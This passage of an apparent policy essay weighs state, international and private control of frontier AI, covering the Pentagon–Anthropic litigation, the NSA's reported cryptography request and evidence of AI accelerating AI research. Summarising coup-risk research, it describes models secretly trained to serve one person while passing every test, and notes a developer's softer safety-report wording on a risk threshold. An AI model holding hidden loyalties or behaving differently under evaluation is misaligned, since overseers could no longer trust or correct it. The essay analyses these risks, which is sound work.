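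*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) also makes nationalisation depend on commercial failure, but for a different reason. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author, Nathan Sanders, think AI is useful but may never be profitable, because models lose their value within months and free competitors are close behind. If the companies collapsed, their researchers could work in national laboratories under congressional oversight, while local or regional utilities ran the data centres. Schneier and Sanders regard AGI as a fanciful goal, so their proposal would make sense even if AI's effects were modest. The condition for nationalisation hasn't been met, since investors have just put about $117 billion into Anthropic.

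Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, rely more directly on the comparison with nuclear technology. In May 2026 they argued in Singapore's Business Times for nationalising parts of the AI industry. States control nuclear technology because it can power a city or destroy one, and Baig and Annett think AI may have a similar capacity for benefit and harm. They also fear that the few companies building the most capable models will turn economic power into political power. Like Sanders, they believe the public has earned a share of the returns, partly because it paid for decades of research.

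Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, objects, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that a government can guard uranium but not code that people have already downloaded. He also points out that "AI" covers several industries. A rogue model may be able to help design a pathogen, but a small company that uses a model to plan deliveries poses no such risk, so any case for nationalisation applies only to the developers of the most capable models. Even for those developers, he expects state ownership to slow progress and produce less capable AI. Someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast would see the slower pace as an advantage, provided that private companies elsewhere didn't overtake the state's laboratory.

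### An international laboratory or consortium

An American project would leave out about 96% of humanity. Supporters of an international project hope sharing ownership would also remove countries' reason to race, because a country would not need to beat a laboratory it partly owns. Their proposals usually start from the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites.

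Each member of CERN has one vote on its council, although rich members pay more. The members share the equipment and publish what they learn. A "CERN for AI" could follow the same voting rule, but its members would also have to agree on secrecy, because publishing the design of a dangerous model would let others build it. CERN took about five years to go from a proposal in 1949 to a working organisation. A laboratory proposed today and set up at that pace would open in late 2031, more than three years after Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder.

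Intelsat moved faster because the United States already had the technology and kept most of the votes. Its members signed the founding agreements in August 1964 and had a satellite in orbit by the following April. The American member held 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5%. The United States could therefore block an important decision alone but needed other members' votes to pass one. Western European countries, with about 30%, could also block one if they voted together. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, have proposed a similar consortium for AGI. Their model gives members unequal power in return for speed, which makes it more plausible than CERN's if AGI is forecast to arrive soon.

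Neither organisation had to ask a country to give up a weapon. Bostrom doubts that the countries and investors who now lead in AI would hand their advantage to a body in which they had little say. He also asks how a project that hired people from nearly 200 countries could keep its secrets. Limiting membership to a few allies would make security easier, but China would then see the consortium as a rival's project that other countries had joined.

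### A ban on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, because it would kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train models without understanding or choosing the aims that result. People could correct an AI with unintended aims while it was weaker than they were. Once it was much stronger, they would have no chance to learn from a failure and try again.

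Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty that would put all large collections of advanced chips under monitoring and forbid research that makes AI more capable. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. Eight such chips, running at 40% of their full speed, would need about a century to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Yudkowsky and Soares want the limit this low because better methods could let a developer build a dangerous model with far less computing. Under their proposal, if a country defied the treaty and diplomacy failed, other countries would have to be willing to destroy its data centres.

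The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for less. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and the former Democratic national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement names no threshold, inspector or penalty, which probably helped such different people agree. It also doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

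People can support a ban without expecting superintelligence soon. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict a date, and somebody who expected superintelligence in 2060 could still want a treaty in place by then. But the case for a ban depends on confidence that superintelligence is possible and that nobody will learn to control it in time. People who doubt either claim will think that a ban is certain to lose medicines and growth, while the danger it is meant to prevent may not exist.

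Amodei objects to stopping AI development because authoritarian governments would continue. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would kill its builders too, so every government has a selfish reason to comply with a treaty to stop. This argument works only if those governments believe the forecast. A ruler who thought the risk was 5% might accept it for the chance to dominate the world, and the treaty would then depend on inspection and force.

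### Why the forecast also counts against a state monopoly

Most of these proposals would give governments more power over AI because AI is expected to be so powerful. But the more powerful AI becomes, the more a government could do with it, including to its own citizens. If AI's impact is modest, a state monopoly on it would resemble the state telephone monopolies that once made people wait months for a line, but a government with a monopoly on superintelligence might be able to rule without its citizens' consent.

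Adam Thierer opposes every form of state ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that people learn which ideas work when many companies try and fail in a market, whereas officials who owned AI systems would have to choose which companies, technical methods and uses to support. He also warns of dangers to speech and to freedom in general. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and generally applicable rules. His economic argument will not persuade people who expect a catastrophe, since they would give up some innovation to avoid one, but his worry about freedom should concern them more than anyone else.

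*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI might help someone seize power. It extends Amodei's point about soldiers who can refuse unlawful orders. AI systems could also replace the officials who might refuse an order or leak it, and a leader could have those systems trained to obey one person. An insider could also secretly train a model to serve him while behaving normally in every test, and later models might inherit this loyalty if the first one helped to build them. Finally, a small group might have sole access to AI with unmatched abilities in hacking, weapons design or strategy.

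A secret national project would make all three dangers worse. One act of sabotage against a single leading model could affect every agency that used it. Classification would keep outside researchers from looking for hidden loyalties, and a military chain of command would train staff to follow orders. Davidson and his colleagues stress that the same things could happen inside a private company. Aschenbrenner thought the private danger was greater, because a constitution, courts and elections constrain the US government, while a chief executive has at most a board. That is a good reason to prefer a constitutional government to an unchecked company, but it applies less to a government that used AI to escape those constraints.

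### Dividing control

Supporters of public control reply that it need not mean control by one person. A country could keep several developers, so that the army, the courts and the legislature didn't all depend on the same model. It could also separate the people who train a model from those who inspect it, and require both groups to agree before anyone used it for policing or war. Davidson and his colleagues recommend measures like these, along with training models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. But every additional developer is another target for spies and another competitor in an AI race.

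A legislature could also oversee the executive. Members with security clearances could review the tests, question the staff and cut off funding. They would need expert advisers who could tell a harmless result from a worrying one, and a majority willing to embarrass a president of its own party.

An international project could give several countries a veto. If five countries each had one, and each independently blocked half of all abuses and a tenth of good decisions, about 3% of abuses and 59% of good decisions would go ahead. Countries that shared an interest in an abuse would not judge it independently, so their vetoes would offer less protection than this.

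The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when members disagree. If every country must consent before a training run begins, any of them can delay it, whereas if stopping a run takes a unanimous vote, a single reckless member can keep it going. A treaty meant to prevent catastrophe would need the first rule, and its members would have to accept that any of them could delay work on a cure for a disease as well as work on a weapon.

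### Atomic energy after 1946

The United States has once before put a whole technology under public ownership because it seemed too dangerous for anyone else to own. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the wartime bomb project from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The commission owned the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that produced it, and hired companies to run the plants. Charles Jennings, who writes on AI strategy, has proposed an AI commission on this model, according to *What AI nationalization could really look like*.

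The precedent supports the case for legislative oversight. The commission had to keep a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed". The committee had its own expert staff and became one of the most powerful in Congress. No president used the bomb to overthrow the constitution. The commission also took charge quickly, in January 1947, seventeen months after Hiroshima.

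The commission's record was worse where it had its own interests to protect. It played down the danger of fallout to people living downwind of its Nevada test site, and Congress did not vote them compensation until 1990. The commission was also supposed to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 because those jobs conflicted. A government that owned AI developers would face a similar conflict, and Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* calls for firewalls between the government's roles. Secrecy also failed to preserve the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the wartime project.

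The comparison with the atomic bomb fails in other ways. The government had paid for the bomb and already owned the factories, so it had no shareholders to compensate, as it might if it took over AI companies. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by counting the stock, but this doesn't work for a model because copying it leaves the original in place. Most importantly, a president can't use a nuclear weapon to run the tax office, read everyone's messages or replace striking workers, whereas advanced AI might do all of these. American democracy's survival under a state monopoly on the bomb is therefore only weak evidence that it would survive one on AI.

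### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how a government behaves when it depends on an AI developer it doesn't own. The two worked together easily until autumn 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic had received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Then the Pentagon asked for the right to put Anthropic's model, Claude, to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

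On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Ackerman had recommended the Defense Production Act to the left three months earlier. Anyone who wants to strengthen that law has to consider how a defence secretary they distrust would use it.

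After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military work. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations saw this as a "power play aimed at destroying the company" (Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*).

The department had acted under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its actions in different courts. On 27 August Judge Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. The only official justification was a four-page memo, most of which the government no longer defended. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose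 workings nobody fully understands, and it had no evidence that Anthropic could access the department's systems once Claude was running there. Its remaining argument was that the department couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) explains that this broader 2018 law treats a product as a risk if someone might manipulate it so that it fails to work as the government needs. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic couldn't alter a model already in use, but it shaped each new version through training, and the department would need new versions. The judges also thought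 the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define risk differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted, and its reason is the most important fact for judging whether it abused its power. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in effect until a court decides otherwise.

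The government had a serious argument. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive military operation abroad, and officials feared that the company might disable its software during another. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, says a company may decline the government's business but can't supply a critical system and keep control over its lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). A chief executive's veto over military operations would not be democratic control either. The appeals court said that the president and the secretary of war must "determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

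However, the department could have bought from another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many, and Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed his right to choose among them. By blacklisting Anthropic, the government weakened the case that having several private developers would restrain the state, because competition protects a supplier's right to refuse only if the government can't blacklist those that do. Judge Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

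Private ownership at least made the conflict visible, because Anthropic could refuse in public, sue, and force the government to produce its four-page memo. If the state had owned the company, an official who objected to using Claude for surveillance could have resigned, but there would have been no contract to dispute and perhaps no record for a judge to read.

### The NSA's request

The government has also tried to slow AI research without taking ownership of companies or passing a law. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics behind the codes that protect banking and private messages. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency asked them to leave any further work to a small team in close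 contact with it.

The talks had begun in the summer. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they might with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. It is unclear whether every company paused. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some existing encryption, but their joint statement announced no pause.

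If this account is right, it is evidence for state involvement. The companies found a danger to every internet user, and officials who understood it responded within months, before any legislature could have acted. VandeHei calls this "smart, proactive thinking" and says the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models. The government gained this influence without nationalising a company, which weakens the argument that public safety requires public ownership.

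VandeHei also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". The review under Trump's June order is formally voluntary, but companies that want federal contracts and saw what happened to Anthropic may not feel free to decline. Outsiders do not know which models the government stopped or whether it treated competitors alike.

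The NSA also has a conflict of interest in guarding this secret. It protects American communications but also breaks other people's codes, and a flaw is more useful to a codebreaker while nobody else knows about it. The agency once kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for years. Hackers obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017, and within weeks other attackers had used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. A secret national project would face the same temptation to keep its discoveries to itself and the same risk of theft, but its tools would be far more powerful.

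According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI down. The public can't check that denial against the anonymous accounts. In 1946 Congress gave a committee of its own members a legal right to know what the Atomic Energy Commission was doing. It could give a committee the same right to know about the government's dealings with AI developers, without nationalising any of them.

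## What the evidence says about the size and speed of AI's effects

Whether Congress needs such a committee next year or could wait until the 2030s depends partly on how much and how soon AI will change society. By late 2026, the evidence on this included large surveys of experts, an outside assessment of research inside Anthropic, and early figures on jobs and output.

### What a large panel of experts expects

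The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members are experts (AI scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy researchers), superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered one round of the survey, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

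In April and May 2026, the panel predicted where AI would stand in 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. The average probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| AI's importance by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
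| Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts on this panel gave AI a 70% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity within 14 years. A sizeable minority forecast a more modest effect.

The panel also estimated when AGI would arrive, using a demanding definition. The system had to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

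These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, and the overall probability doesn't reach one half until the late 2050s. The wording also matters because panellists were predicting the panel's future verdict, not AGI itself. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that a critic writing as titotal showed the institute had misdescribed the answers to an earlier question with a similar framing, and that the institute corrected its report.

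Even if AGI in this sense arrives late, AI could cause trouble much sooner. A developer could automate its own research years before AI beats good professionals in every office job at a competitive price.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) split the variation in experts' economic forecasts into the part that comes from beliefs about the pace of AI progress and the part that comes from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do once it existed. The second part was larger. Economists who agree about a model's capabilities could therefore still expect very different growth, so a few more years of testing models may not settle most of the disagreement.

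### Forecasts from November 2026

At the start of the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

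Patel's main reason is progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Patel grants that models have been much better at settling precise questions than at inventing theories. The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that they can come up with powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because developers need to know that a training method works but don't need a theory of why. He thinks a model can find out what works by combining old ideas and trying them persistently.

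One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a training method may take a large share of a company's chips for weeks. It is harder to keep trying when each attempt takes so much computing, and someone still has to choose which attempts to make.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because today's models lack basic abilities to learn. He expects AI research to be automated first and the other professions to follow as a result.

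In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep improving AI research on a fixed stock of chips and data, so that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to assign that a high probability. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

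Even Erdil, the sceptic in that debate, gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, the same chance that the panel's figures imply for AGI by 2039. People who debate superintelligence on podcasts are not a random sample of experts. The panel also answered in spring, before the mathematical results and the measurements of AI research that came out later that year.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

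The most direct measurement comes from the testing group METR, which placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

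METR based the estimate on an index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the staff tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

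Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and METR's staff disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Progress has also sped up before for a different reason. Three of the four capability measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* show faster progress than a straight line from 2023 would predict, apparently because developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

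If METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. Call the two growth rates *c* and *m*. If total growth doubles while computing grows as before, methods must improve faster by a factor of:

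(2(c + m) − c) / m = 2 + c/m

Progress in methods would have sped up by a factor of 3 if computing and methods used to contribute equally, and by 2.5 if computing contributed half as much as methods. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the overall speed-up and AI's share of it. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people, so she assumes that progress in methods rises with the square root of researchers' labour. Progress two to three times as fast then needs four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

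Answers to a hypothetical survey question at OpenAI imply a much smaller number than 12. The median researcher was willing to lose 40% of the team's headcount to keep its frontier coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as the full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. The companies may differ, and some researchers may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of none. But the gap between 1.7 and 12 is a reason to distrust both self-reports. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size and framing, and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

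OpenAI also tracks which research tasks its agents finish without human help. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

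These rates may explain why people still have to supervise the agents. If a project required five tasks in a row, each with a 35% chance of success, and nobody corrected mistakes, the agents would finish about one project in 200. With a 79% chance per task, they would finish almost a third. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. By then, its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work, but very little of their output was high-level planning.

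The results at both companies favour the fast forecast over the modest one, since doubling the speed of a leading developer's research would be hard to reconcile with a slowdown in AI progress. They do not show whether AI can take over the parts of research that people still do.

### Where agents still fall short

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades them by the standards it sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks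 the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's capability index but 17 points apart on Epoch's real work. METR used a version of that index to measure Anthropic's acceleration, so its twofold figure may overstate or understate how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at work that can't be reduced to a test.

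A second study, CRUX, tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research and write it up. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers. The researchers see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers, where AI is improving rapidly, and open-ended ones. But rejection is a coarse measure, because reviewers also reject most human papers at leading conferences, and an agent that found one good training method would be useful to a developer even if it wrote the method up badly. The models tested are also some months old, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer ones.

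Both studies support slower forecasts, though neither rules out a fast one. The best score on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, if Epoch graded both rounds the same way. The remaining disagreement is whether AI research is more like proving a theorem or planning a research programme. Patel thinks it is more like proving a theorem. OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents do the parts of the work that can be checked, while people do the planning.

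### What has reached the wider economy

AI's effects should show up first in software, because programmers use AI more than almost anyone and face little regulation. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If writing code had been the only obstacle, releases would have grown about as much as coding did. People still have to decide what to build, review and test it, and find users. This is what we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks, even in an industry with unusually few of them.

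AI's effect on the overall economy so far comes mostly from building data centres. In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that this construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The gain is small relative to the spending because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%, or $180 billion a year. This total reflects extra spending and would fade if the building stopped, whereas Acemoglu's similar figure of 0.66% is a forecast of lasting productivity gains over ten years. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains so far "debatable and not large".

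The employment figures are more striking but harder to interpret. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November, according to Axios, that US white-collar employment is 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The institute considers AI a possible cause.

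The timing is a reason for caution about attributing the decline to AI, because it began five months after the launch of ChatGPT, when AI could do little office work unaided. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates had risen sharply, which would also have discouraged hiring. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued. If AI did cause most of the gap, a loss of around 1% of all US jobs would already be a larger disruption than the modest forecast implies. It would also have happened without a matching rise in measured productivity, a combination Acemoglu has warned about.

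A small effect on GDP in 2026 is roughly what supporters of the modest, slow and fast forecasts would all have predicted. Weak productivity figures therefore fit the modest and slow forecasts equally well. They are also little evidence against the fast forecast, because its supporters expect AI to transform research inside a few companies before it transforms much else.

### Who gains from each forecast

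A company raising billions of dollars benefits when investors expect AI to transform the world. OpenAI and Anthropic also gain influence, because governments consult the people who seem to be building the most important technology. Outsiders therefore have good reason to discount both companies' predictions.

Developers don't always have an interest in reporting large effects, though. Anthropic's safety policy treats AI doubling the pace of progress as a warning threshold. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's staff, who read the private version, considered it plausible that Anthropic's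 July models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The more cautious wording appeared in the safety report, where crossing the threshold would have been unwelcome.

Hype doesn't fully explain OpenAI's behaviour either. In September, it published its first data on research acceleration at the same time as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). His call is weak evidence of sincerity, because asking for rules can also make a company look important and responsible, but companies rarely promote a product by proposing to slow its development.

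People who forecast small or slow effects have interests too. An economist who has published a low estimate would be embarrassed to raise it tenfold. Kapoor and colleagues have just founded an organisation on the premise that bottlenecks will determine the pace of change. Established professions can use a small forecast to argue that they don't need reorganising, and technology companies can use one to argue that their products need no new rules.

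The evaluators have some stake in their findings. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the evaluation and needs the company's consent to do another. Its work would also matter less if AI turned out to be harmless. Epoch's staff had a personal stake because they were judging whether AI could do their own jobs.

One way to discount all this is to rely on what people report against their own interest, and on results that anyone can check. The validity of a computer-checked proof doesn't depend on who announces it. OpenAI had no commercial reason to publish a 25% success rate at writing serving code. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, although their case would be easier if progress were stalling. Erdil works for a leading developer but gives an intelligence explosion much lower odds than Kokotajlo does. This evidence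 shows rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers and a real speed-up in AI research, though the size of that speed-up is uncertain. It shows little sign yet of higher productivity elsewhere. The claim that research will soon run without people is still a forecast.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters to predict developments in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Expertise in a subject is therefore not enough reason to prefer one person's forecast to another's.

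Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have tended to be too low. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that the model completes at a given success rate. In spring 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. LEAP's median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the progress that the panel expected over eight months had arrived within three weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities had also become harder to measure.

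The panel's views on AI's importance have moved in the same direction. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating on Silver's ten-level scale rose by 0.2 levels for experts and about 0.4 for superforecasters. Good forecasters should be as likely to revise downwards as upwards, because their forecasts should already account for any trend they can see. A single upward revision proves little, but repeated ones would suggest that the panel's ratings are still too low.

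Forecasts of AI's effects on society seem to have been less accurate, though the evidence is thin. Most of Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions of these effects were wrong about the direction of change, and even Acemoglu expected useful applications sooner than they arrived.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace would now put events several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Eighteen months is too short a record to confirm a forecast that ends in superintelligence, but the scenario's early predictions have been more accurate than most of its critics expected.

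### Results that would change a fair reader's mind

The difference between the slow and fast forecasts depends heavily on whether the speed-up in research grows. If research stays at twice its old pace, developers will make what used to be ten years' progress in five. If the speed-up doubles every year, from two to four to eight times the old pace, they will make 14 years' progress in three. Cotra points out that even keeping research at twice its old pace requires AI to become steadily more useful, because discoveries get harder to find. If the speed-up shrank towards one, that would suggest discoveries were getting harder to find faster than AI was becoming more useful.

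The thresholds in this table are matters of judgement, but each result would be much more likely under one expectation than under its rivals.

| Result | Expectation it favours |
|---|---|
| Evaluators measure a speed-up of four or more at several developers, and growth in computing doesn't explain it | Transformation within years |
| Agents plan and complete open-ended research that expert reviewers accept | Transformation within years |
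| The speed-up stays near two, and people still choose the experiments in 2029 | Transformation over decades |
| Productivity growth rises by a full percentage point for several years across many industries | Transformation, at either speed |
| Models match experts on open-ended work, but productivity stays on its old path for a decade | Modest effects |

Other results would be weaker evidence than they seem. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and fold laundry at roughly human speed. Because he forecasts slower progress than Kokotajlo does, seeing AI do these things would not support Kokotajlo's view. The absence of an intelligence explosion before 2029 would not refute Kokotajlo's view either. Suppose a reader gives the two men's views equal weight, and takes the chance of an explosion by then to be 50% on Kokotajlo's view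 and 20% on Erdil's. The weight on Kokotajlo's view should rise to 71% if the explosion happens, but fall only to 38% if it doesn't, because he had allowed an even chance that it wouldn't.

Official statistics will eventually show any change in productivity, although it takes years of data to distinguish a trend from a temporary rise. The first result in the table would be visible much sooner, but only to people inside the companies. OpenAI has proposed that all developers publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, but it has set no date for its own next update.

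## Choosing rules while forecasts differ

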